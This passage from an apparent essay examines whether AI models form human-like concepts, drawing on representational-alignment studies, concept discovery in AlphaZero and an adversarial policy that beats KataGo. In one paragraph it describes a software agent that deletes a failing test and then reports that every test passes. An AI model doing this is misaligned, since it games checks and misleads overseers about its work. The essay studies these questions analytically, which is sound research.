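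This reply makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but testing it would require a list of the natural abstractions in some realistic environment, or at least a way to recognise them. Without either, a defender can explain any missing concept by saying that the agent wasn't capable enough or didn't need it.

The pixel game is also a less direct counterexample than it first appears. Every pixel is random at the start of each game, so no pixel carries information about any other and the grid has no structure to summarise. Under the hypothesis, the world supplies the concepts where it has such structure, so in a world without any, the goal determines which concepts are useful. The game is a fair model of concepts that people have because of what they want, and some safety words may well name such concepts.

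Another reply is to suppose that both agents share a board. To predict which pixels its rival will flip, each agent must then learn the other's categories, even though it doesn't need them for its own goal. People are part of the environment of any AI system that works with them, so the system has a reason to learn human concepts whether or not those concepts are natural in any deeper sense. However, an agent that learns "rim" to predict its rival can still use "top half" to choose its own moves. An AI system could likewise learn a human concept to predict people without acting on that concept itself.

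### Whether convergence stops at the human scale

Another objection is that current models do converge, but not on the structure of reality. Cameras mostly record the wavelengths that people can see, and people photograph and write about what interests them. Models that agree about dogs and chairs may therefore have learned what is common to human records of the world. More datasets would broaden those records, but humans would still have chosen the instruments and what to measure with them.

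The objection also relies on physics, where theories that work at different scales often don't fit together neatly. Light behaves like rays at large scales and like waves at small ones, but near the bright lines where rays bunch together, ray theory predicts infinite brightness and wave theory needs special approximations. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that such regions between theories are common and need their own concepts. Even the entropy of a gas depends on how finely a physicist groups the possible arrangements of its molecules. If nature doesn't fix the grouping, an observer working at another scale might have different concepts.

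Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is consistent with most of this. It covers what follows if a latent meets the conditions over a particular pair of observations, and doesn't imply that one set of latents works at every scale. Critics also point out that temperature has a different physical basis in a gas of molecules than in a gas of light. This is only a small problem for the theorem, because its conditions require that the temperature can be inferred from each chunk, not that temperature consists of the same thing in every substance. The objection is a bigger problem for the broader hypothesis that natural latents are common and that people already have words for them.

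Convergence at the human scale could be enough for safety claims, because assessors need agreement about deception and harm, which happen among people. But the reason to expect that agreement would then be that developers train models on human records, a practice that could change. There would be less reason to expect human concepts in a system that learned mainly from its own experiments or from simulations of quantum mechanics.

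### Natural and merely convergent abstractions

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a weaker view proposed in 2026, holds that minds form similar concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures. The model comes from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all had to swim fast. The similarity also depends on the backbone they all inherited. Squid, which hunt in the same water without a backbone, have a very different shape. The pressure to compress information is nearly universal among minds, so arithmetic and the idea of a solid object should turn up almost everywhere. Other concepts may depend on details of a learner's design that nobody has identified yet.

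Ordinary tests can fail to distinguish natural abstractions from merely convergent ones. If an abstraction is natural, capable systems should still learn it when their architecture or training objective changes. A merely convergent abstraction may be lost under those changes, and a hard search may also turn up cases where two systems that seemed to share it disagree.

Image classifiers, for example, agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. When a picture of a cloud was altered to make these classifiers label it a mountain, the changes added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow, so people could also see that it looked more like a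 mountain. This closer match with human vision depended on a design choice as well as the photographs.

More capable classifiers may make fewer such mistakes than the original ones, which were narrow systems, as a defender of natural abstractions could argue. But the natural-latent theorem gives no reason to expect this. Specially altered pictures almost never occur among ordinary photographs, so they contribute almost nothing to the average errors in the theorem. Two agents could therefore meet all the theorem's conditions very closely and still disagree about every altered picture.

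The same could be true of moral concepts. A model's idea of good behaviour might match the human idea in nearly every conversation tested. If the idea is natural in the strong sense, heavy optimisation towards it should produce results that people also call good. If it is merely convergent, heavy optimisation could find the cases where the two ideas differ, like the search for toaster-like apples. The convergent hypothesis is the safer assumption for assessors, because it explains the agreement seen so far without predicting that it will continue under heavy optimisation.

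### Trees, the things people care about, and values

*Alignment By Default*, an earlier post in the same debate, compares human values with trees. A detailed enough physical model of a forest contains all the information about its trees, and a similar model of a town would contain its inhabitants' values. Both the trees and the values are hard to find among the other details. Trees should be easier to find if "tree" is a natural abstraction, because a learner that predicts forests would probably use that concept.

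It is less clear whether values are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the positions of atoms. Wentworth calls the things people care about the inputs to human values, and many of them are good candidates for natural abstractions. But two people can have the same concept of a forest and disagree about whether to cut a forest down. Values also differ between cultures, which might mean that they are not a natural abstraction, although people who disagree about liberty must share some concept of liberty to argue about it.

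Discussions of the hypothesis sometimes mix up these levels. Summaries report that Wentworth sees about a 70% chance that systems trained to predict the world will end up with a simple representation of human values. According to a later comment on one of these summaries, the figure covered both the hypothesis and the claim that the inputs to values are natural, while the naturalness of values themselves is more uncertain. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model will learn what people value.

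"Harm" belongs partly with the inputs and partly with the values. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the loss is evident from the missing files, the failed backups and the cancelled appointments, any of which might be enough to show it. This redundancy makes the loss a good candidate for a natural abstraction. But the deletion would be harmless if the hospital had asked for it, and even an unwanted loss might be the lesser evil if the alternative was exposing every patient's records. Whether an outcome counts as harm depends on what would otherwise have happened and on whose interests matter, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on all the physical facts. A model can learn how a particular group uses the word, as the agents on the shared board learn each other's categories, but another group may use it differently.

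"Deception" has a more factual core. Typically someone believes one thing and acts so that someone else will believe another. This pattern recurs, and recognizing it helps predict what deceivers will say next and what their victims will do. A capable learner would therefore have good reason to form a concept of it. The concept's boundaries are less certain, because people disagree about whether a bluff in poker or a convenient silence counts as deception.

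Individual cases of deception may also fail the redundancy condition, because a competent deceiver tries to remove the evidence. The software agent described earlier deletes a failing test before it reports that every test passes. Its report and the remaining tests look like those of an honest agent. Someone who compares the old and new versions of the suite would see that a test is missing, but not why the agent deleted it. The deception may be recoverable only from the agent's own reasoning, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that another observer's latent will contain it. A model and an assessor could agree on what deception is in general and still disagree about whether this report was deceptive.

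## Whether models group things as humans do

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would support premise 2 if everyday human concepts met its conditions, but nobody has shown that they do. Researchers can test the premise more directly by giving people and models the same items and comparing the groupings. For everyday objects, people and models agree well on broad categories and less well on finer structure. It is less clear whether this agreement comes from the world itself or from the human data that models are trained on.

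### Measuring how people group things

In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a lion, a house cat and a dog, someone who thinks of biological families will pick the dog, and someone who thinks of pets will pick the lion. From enough choices, researchers can work out a layout in which objects that people rarely separate lie close together. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 online participants (described in Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*). The choices cover 1,854 objects from an image database called THINGS, which many comparisons with models now use.

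Other experiments ask people to rate how similar two words are on a numerical scale. Both methods measure similarity, so neither directly shows where people draw the boundary of a word. Typicality ratings give better evidence of that boundary. Participants rate how good an example of a category something is, and they tend to rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. People often disagree about whether items with low ratings belong to the category.

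Brain recordings allow a comparison that doesn't depend on people's answers. Researchers show the same stimuli to a person in a scanner and to a model. They then look for weights $W$ that predict the brain's responses $Y$ from the model's activations $X$, by minimising

$$\|Y-XW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights small. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new stimuli.

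The fitted weights make this a lenient test. Suppose a network encodes each photograph as two numbers, 0 or 1 for fur and 0 or 10 for snow. A wolf on snow is (1, 10), a wolf on grass is (1, 0), and a car on snow is (0, 10). The wolf on snow is one unit from the car and ten units from the wolf on grass. Yet the network would perfectly predict the response of a brain region that responds only to fur, because the fit can give snow a weight of zero. A high brain score means that the model's activations contain the information a region responds to, but the model may group things by other features.

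### Concepts inferred from definitions

*Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the closest matches so far. The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B, an open language model, a series of definitions, each followed by the word it defined, and then a new definition to name. With 24 examples, the model produced exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers took the activations just before the answer as the model's representation of the concept, which avoids the ambiguity of single words such as "bat".

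These representations predicted 63.2% of people's odd-one-out choices, even though the people had looked at pictures and the model had only definitions. Random guessing would predict 33.3%. People often disagree about a triplet, so Xu and colleagues estimated that no predictor could do better than about 67.7%. The model therefore covered about 87% of the distance between guessing and that limit. Older word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context, covered 43%.

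The match held on other tasks. The model's similarity scores correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for the word vectors. It placed objects in human categories such as animals and food with 92% accuracy. Xu and colleagues also used it to predict people's ratings of particular properties, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation across 52 combinations of category and property was 0.82, although the model did poorly on the age of clothing. Its representations also predicted brain activity in people looking at pictures. Human similarity judgements reflected information that the model lacked, especially about colour, followed by texture and shape, which text may describe badly.

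Xu and colleagues also tested 66 other language models. The better a model was at naming concepts, the more its layout resembled that of LLaMA3-70B, with a correlation of 0.87. So competent language models seem to share a layout, and at least one version of it is close to the human one. In a study by Du and colleagues, summarised in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision picked the odd one out from sets of items. Their choices yielded interpretable dimensions, such as "animal-related", that aligned strongly with those from human choices.

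But the layout may depend on the task. In LLaMA3-70B it hardly changed once the model had seen 24 examples, but all of them were definitions. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models' concepts shifted from one task to another, while people's stayed consistent across cultures. Xu and colleagues also caution that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. Their results are good evidence that models and people share similarity relations, but don't show whether the concepts play the same role in both.

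### The same categories, but different typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found a less even match. They compared more than 40 language models with data from classic 1970s experiments covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered each model's word representations and scored the clusters against the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' best layers scored about 0.55, while BERT-large, a small and old model by current standards, scored 0.60.

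The researchers then measured how close each item was to the name of its category. In a model with human-like typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's ratings of typicality was below 0.2, and the best older models reached about 0.4. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's ratings less well than the input layer did.

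For a safety word like "deception", this means that a model could classify clear cases, such as forged signatures, as people do but classify marginal cases differently.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. The distance between "robin" and "bird" is a crude measure of typicality, since words can also be close because they often occur together. Xu and colleagues' success with graded properties suggests that models have more graded knowledge than this measure detects, at least when definitions and examples supply the context. Shani and colleagues also needed access to activations, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5. Their finding is safest read as a claim about how open models arrange words internally, and it doesn't show that a current model would answer badly if asked how typical a bird a penguin is.

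### Whether the shared part is the human part

Premise 2 implies that the features models share should match people better than the features peculiar to each model. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this on 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects. They summarised each model's layout with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight, and scored each dimension by how reliably it reappeared in the other models.

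The widely shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by subject, such as animals or food. Human raters could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. The researchers then split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more shared half also better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain involved in recognising objects.

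These differences are in the direction that premise 2 requires, but they are small. If the ceiling is again about 67.7%, the more shared half of the dimensions closes only a quarter of the gap between guessing and the ceiling, although that half has just 25 dimensions. The less shared dimensions also contributed about as much to a model's overall layout as the more shared ones. Two photographs can therefore be close together in a model partly because of dimensions that people can't interpret.

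If models became human-like by converging on reality, larger and more capable ones should also predict brain activity better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies, several of which found that brain scores rose with model size. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A wider model provides more features for predicting brain activity, which can raise the score, much as width inflated the CKA scores. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already brought models near the maximum brain score. Further training improved their text prediction but did not raise their brain scores.

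López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports the platonic hypothesis, though not uniformly. That seems to overstate the evidence on scale. The effect of scale is also modest in vision. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one design in several sizes. The average brain score rose only from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion.

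### Likeness learned from people

One objection to natural abstractions was that models may have learned only what human records have in common. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) explain the match between models and people similarly. They point out that people also choose the labels for training images, and that network designs borrow from human vision. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and finds important. On this view, models resemble people because their Umwelts overlap, and a system with very different data, senses and goals would have different representations without being any worse.

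Language models inherit human groupings even more directly, because text already contains them. Cooks write about tomatoes alongside onions and carrots, so a model that predicts recipes well will put tomatoes near the vegetables, although botanists class them as fruit. Word vectors made years before modern language models record little more than which words occur together, yet Shani and colleagues found that they matched the human categories about as well as many current models did. Much of the agreement on categories can therefore come from simple patterns in human writing.

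Learning from people can also make models more alike. Mahner and colleagues examined nine vision models that had received extra training on human similarity judgements. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other models. Agreement among models may therefore result partly from training on human judgements. Another possibility is that people have already found the dimensions that suit the visual world, and the extra training only speeds up a convergence that would have happened anyway.

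The two explanations can both be partly true. People write about lions and tigers together because the animals are alike, so a model that learns the grouping from text learns a fact about the world second-hand. Systems that learn mainly from self-play or reinforcement learning, in which actions earn rewards, can help separate the explanations because they need few or no human examples. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is the best-known case. A language model that undergoes reinforcement learning after training on internet text is a poor test because it starts with the concepts it learned from people.

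| Case | If the world forces the likeness | If the likeness is inherited |
|---|---|---|
| A system learns from rewards alone | It forms human-like concepts wherever its task depends on the same structure | It resembles people only as far as they shaped its task, senses and design |
| A system gets equal skill from less human data | Likeness hardly changes | Likeness falls |
| A system becomes more skilled without more human data | Likeness rises | Likeness stays level or falls |
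| A concept rests on human convention | There is no reason to expect a match | The match depends on what the training data record |

### Evidence from unusual training data

Raugel and colleagues came close to testing the effect of making training data less human. They trained three copies of a vision network from scratch, each on ten million unlabelled images. The first copy learned from everyday images, including public Instagram posts and street views, the second from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. They then measured how well each copy predicted the brain activity of people looking at ordinary scenes and objects.

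All three copies became more brain-like with training, so some of the likeness doesn't require pictures of human life. But the copy trained on everyday images scored highest in most of the brain regions, from early visual areas to the prefrontal cortex. The researchers suggest that satellite and cell images are enough for partial convergence in the early visual areas, which handle simple properties of an image. The results therefore partly support each explanation. However, only one copy had trained on images like those shown during the brain recordings, so the others may have scored lower because the test images were unfamiliar to them.

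There is less evidence on systems that learn from rewards. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents that had to act on noisy, changing information developed behaviour and internal dynamics like those of primates. They learned from rewards rather than from examples of primate decisions, so the demands of the task probably explain much of the similarity. However, weighing noisy evidence is much simpler than having a concept of permission.

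*Reason to Play* (2026) favours inheritance. It compared the brain activity of people learning games with the activations of reasoning language models and of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In visual areas, the best reasoning models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best agent stayed below 0.015. The agents scored about the same as a reasoning model with random weights, so learning to play from rewards made them hardly more brain-like than an untrained network.

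The random-weights model makes it unlikely that the reasoning models scored higher just because of their size. But the reasoning models differ from the agents in both design and training data, and either difference could have affected the scores. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) notes that other work has linked the features of reinforcement-learning agents to players' brain activity. The agents' low scores may therefore be specific to these agents or games. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one network to the same skill level, one with human examples and one without, and give both the odd-one-out task.

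Most likely, the world and the task account for many simple perceptual features, and human records supply much of the rest. This is mostly a guess for abstract concepts, because these experiments tested perception and game play.

### What inherited likeness is worth

A concept that a model inherits from people can still be the right one. A trainee accountant learns what counts as fraud from colleagues and textbooks, and she has the concept even though she didn't discover it herself. For words that rest on convention, human records may even be the better source. Whether a manager's spoken approval authorises a payment depends on how people treat such approvals. A model can learn this from human records, but a system that learned only from physical experiments would have no reason to get it right. If a safety claim concerns a model as it is now, whether the model groups cases as people do matters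 more than what caused the similarity.

The cause matters more once training continues. If a task requires a concept, a system that lost it would do worse, so training would tend to restore it. An inherited concept has that protection only while training still rewards using it as people do. Suppose developers take a language model that distinguishes authorised from unauthorised deletions and train it further on programming tasks, scored only by whether the finished program runs. If the score never depends on who approved a deletion, training does nothing to maintain the distinction. It may survive anyway, but it could also blur or stop affecting what the model does.

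Some evidence suggests that further training makes models less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how well models predict human behaviour before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a product. Predictions got worse after instruction training (an average effect size of 0.11), reasoning training (0.14) and training on images (0.07). These effects are slight, since researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, but the raw model did better in almost every direct comparison. Across successive generations of Qwen models, the raw versions became more human-like, while the gap between them and the instruction-trained versions grew.

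Studdiford and colleagues found the opposite for instruction training. They asked 77 open models which of two objects was more like a third, and used the answers to arrange 128 objects by similarity for each model. Instruction-trained models produced arrangements closer to the human one than raw models did, whereas the number of parameters mattered little. The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed. Studdiford and colleagues required models to reply with only an object's name, which is easier for a model trained to follow instructions, while the other study scored the probabilities that models gave to people's responses. Further training can evidently bring a model closer to people in one respect and move it away in another. An assessor would therefore need to repeat any comparison between a model's concepts and people's after each substantial round of training, using the words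 that the safety claim relies on.

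## Novel concepts in superhuman chess and Go systems

AlphaZero, the self-taught chess system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays far better than any person, so it can be used to test premise 4, that models and humans still share concepts when the models surpass their human assessors. Such a system might have concepts that no human has had, and might lack some that every human player has.

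### Human chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore many continuations and choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network alone.

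The researchers expressed each concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. The number can be a yes-or-no value, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or a matter of degree, such as how mobile the pieces are. Some of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation formulas encode human chess knowledge, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on AlphaZero's activations in positions from human games, then tested it on positions not used to train the probe. They repeated this at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

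The probes could reconstruct many of the concepts at least partly, and often much better than from the raw board or an untrained network. Accuracy typically stayed low for about the first 32,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from human play, so these results are good evidence that a shared task can produce shared concepts, although people invented the task.

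McGrath and colleagues also checked how the concepts relate to the network's judgement of a position. They took the network's predicted result, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and approximated it from the values $c_1,\dots,c_N$ of human concepts:

$$\hat v=\tanh(w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_Nc_N+b).$$

The weights $w_i$ measure how much each concept contributes, $b$ is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the concepts were differences between the two sides' counts of each piece, the weights ended up close to the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material (the total value of a side's pieces) mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. A probe could read a Stockfish score called "imbalance" from the early layers, but the score ended up with almost no weight, so a network can contain a human concept that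 it hardly uses in its evaluation.

The overlap also has limits. All the test positions came from human games, so the probes provide little evidence about positions that only AlphaZero would reach. For many concepts, probe accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations of the later layers into recurring components but couldn't explain most of them. AlphaZero's match with Stockfish's measure of threats grew at first, then weakened as AlphaZero became stronger. AlphaZero may have moved away from the human concept of a threat, but Stockfish's formula is only a rough version of that concept, and a strong human player's judgement would differ from it too.

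Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". Another possible explanation, which McGrath and colleagues raise for AlphaZero, is that the later layers are mainly selecting a move.

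### Concepts from preferred and rejected lines

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help with a task, and represent it as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer of the network.

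AlphaZero's search examines many lines of play and prefers one of them. If a concept motivates that choice, there should be more of it along the preferred line than along a rejected one. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected line. The method then looks for

$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every } t\le T,$$

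where $T$ is the length of the line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries of $v$, sets most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few of the network's numbers. Read literally, the condition allows a vector made up entirely of zeros, so a working version has to require some gap between the two sides.

Suppose the activations consist of only three numbers. Along the preferred line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), and along the rejected line they are (2, 3, 1) and then (3, 4, 2). The second number is higher on the preferred line at both steps, while the others don't separate the lines consistently. The method would therefore return a vector that picks out the second number, but it wouldn't show what that number represents.

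AlphaZero sometimes chooses a line because that line avoids something, and in those cases the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off a move or more later, which rules out directions that fit one comparison by chance. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions in which two versions of it chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 60% of the points.

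Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, out of a possible 16,384. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544.

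The researchers take the extra 5% at layer 19 as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. This is weak evidence, because a direction in activation space need not be a useful idea, and AlphaZero's games may simply lead to stranger positions. The researchers point out that AlphaZero's positions have a slightly lower rank than the human ones (728 against 730) before the network processes them. But the rank of the raw boards reveals little about how the pieces are combined, and unusual combinations could produce the additional directions.

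### Two filters

The search yields many directions, but a lot of them are already familiar or useful in only one position. The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues collected positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They then chose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

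This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper attributes the figure to the choice of student, so many of the rejected candidates may have been ideas that weaker versions already had, rather than unteachable ideas. For the concepts that remained, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

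As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved less on both the concept's positions and random positions. The students trained on the selected positions must therefore have learned something about good chess in general as well as the particular idea.

The second filter tested novelty. The researchers approximated each concept's vector as a weighted sum of $k$ basis directions, once with directions from human games and once with directions from AlphaZero's games. A candidate passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 or 18 survived both filters.

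An idea can pass the second filter without being new to people. Strong players may know an idea but seldom dare to use it, so it could be more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in theirs. Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical test because judgements of novelty are subjective. Almost any complex chess idea resembles an older, more general one, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

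### The queen sacrifice

The paper illustrates one surviving concept with two puzzles. In the first, a grandmaster playing White chooses to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the grandmaster's square, which gives the same position except that the black pawn has advanced one square.

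Black then castles, putting the king behind that pawn. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual values. White doesn't win the material back at once but keeps bringing pieces into play, while the advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable. The sacrifice leaves White better here, but it would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

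In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on the side where White's king stands. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles involve using threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, but they concede that what the two have in common may not be obvious. Although they can list positions that fit the concept's vector, they can't give a definition that would let a player work out which positions the concept covers.

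### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the experiment. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

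| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the last score as 44%, which matches 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points. With either total, the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before.

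The group went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which the paper gives a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

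A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers made this comparison for the student networks. The grandmasters may therefore have improved partly because they learned what sort of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen puzzles with surprising solutions, a world champion is likely to look beyond the natural move in the next dozen. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already routinely look for surprising moves. This weakens the objection, but the student networks also got better at random positions, so some general benefit seems likely for the grandmasters too.

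A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is sensible because AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, but some of AlphaZero's preferences are arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero in a well-known opening position where many players consider two replies equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favoured the alternative almost as strongly. Schut and colleagues left out pairs of lines with similar evaluations, which should exclude most cases like this, but they relied on AlphaZero's own evaluations. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may therefore have come from learning to predict one program's arbitrary preferences.

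Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and conclude that people at the highest level can learn from AlphaZero's internal knowledge. Their results support this conclusion for some ideas, but are much weaker evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters had kept only ideas that a weaker network could learn quickly from examples. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations. The learners were among the best players in the world, whereas people who assess an AI system are rarely so expert in its field.

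### A new concept or a new weighting

Schut and colleagues use "superhuman knowledge" to mean both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge that they do have. In the formula for AlphaZero's evaluation, a player who reasons in a new way might give different weights to the same concepts $c_1,\dots,c_N$ that everyone else uses, while a player with new knowledge might use an additional concept, $c_{N+1}$, that nobody could work out from the others.

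Suppose White is three points behind in material but has an attack worth four units. A player who weights material at 1 and attack at 0.5 scores the position −3 + 2 = −1 and avoids it. A player who weights both at 1 scores it −3 + 4 = 1 and aims for it. They would describe the position in the same words but choose different moves. By contrast, a player with a new concept could reliably tell apart two positions that a player without it would describe identically.

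The queen sacrifice looks more like a new weighting of familiar ideas. Players already have names for its parts: a provoked weakness, a sacrifice and an exposed king. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. Their graph linking the queen sacrifice concept to known ones connects it to standard measures of space and recapture.

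But a change of fixed weights can't fully explain it, because the sacrifice works only if the pawn has advanced, so the value of the pawn move depends on whether the sacrifice is available. A formula could include a term for the combination, and players who met it often enough might give it a name. Many ordinary concepts started this way, or could have. Checkmate, for instance, combines two simpler facts, that the king is under attack and that no legal move ends the attack. The line between a new concept and a new use of old ones is therefore blurred. It may be more useful to ask whether people can describe what the system is responding to, even if the description is long, as they mostly can in the published chess examples.

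A new weighting of familiar concepts is easier for an assessor to understand than a new concept. A system that gives less weight to material than people do will make surprising moves, but the assessor can still describe what it gave up and what it gained. If a system relied on a distinction with no human counterpart, it might act differently in two situations that the assessor would describe in the same words. The chess studies haven't shown that AlphaZero does this or ruled it out, since most of the components in its later layers remain unexplained.

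### A group of stones that superhuman Go systems misjudge

Go offers an example of the opposite problem, in which superhuman systems lack something that amateurs have. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if it can survive correct play by the opponent, and dead if it can't. Players have to judge this throughout the game, because losing a large group usually decides the result.

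KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play, in much the same way as AlphaZero, and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. This opponent loses to amateurs, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It lures KataGo into building a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

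For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until quite late. A human of KataGo's usual strength would have found the saving moves easily, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one.

KataGo could hardly beat professionals without judging most groups correctly, so its concept of a living group must match the human one in nearly all normal positions. Rings are very rare in ordinary play. To check that the ring itself caused the errors, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This didn't affect which groups were alive, the best next moves, or who was ahead, but many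 versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

A few of the network's channels (sets of units that cover the whole board) also reacted strongly to whether the ring was closed. They reacted less strongly when the ring was alive, and showed nothing unusual when the researchers made a similar change to a ring that was already broken.

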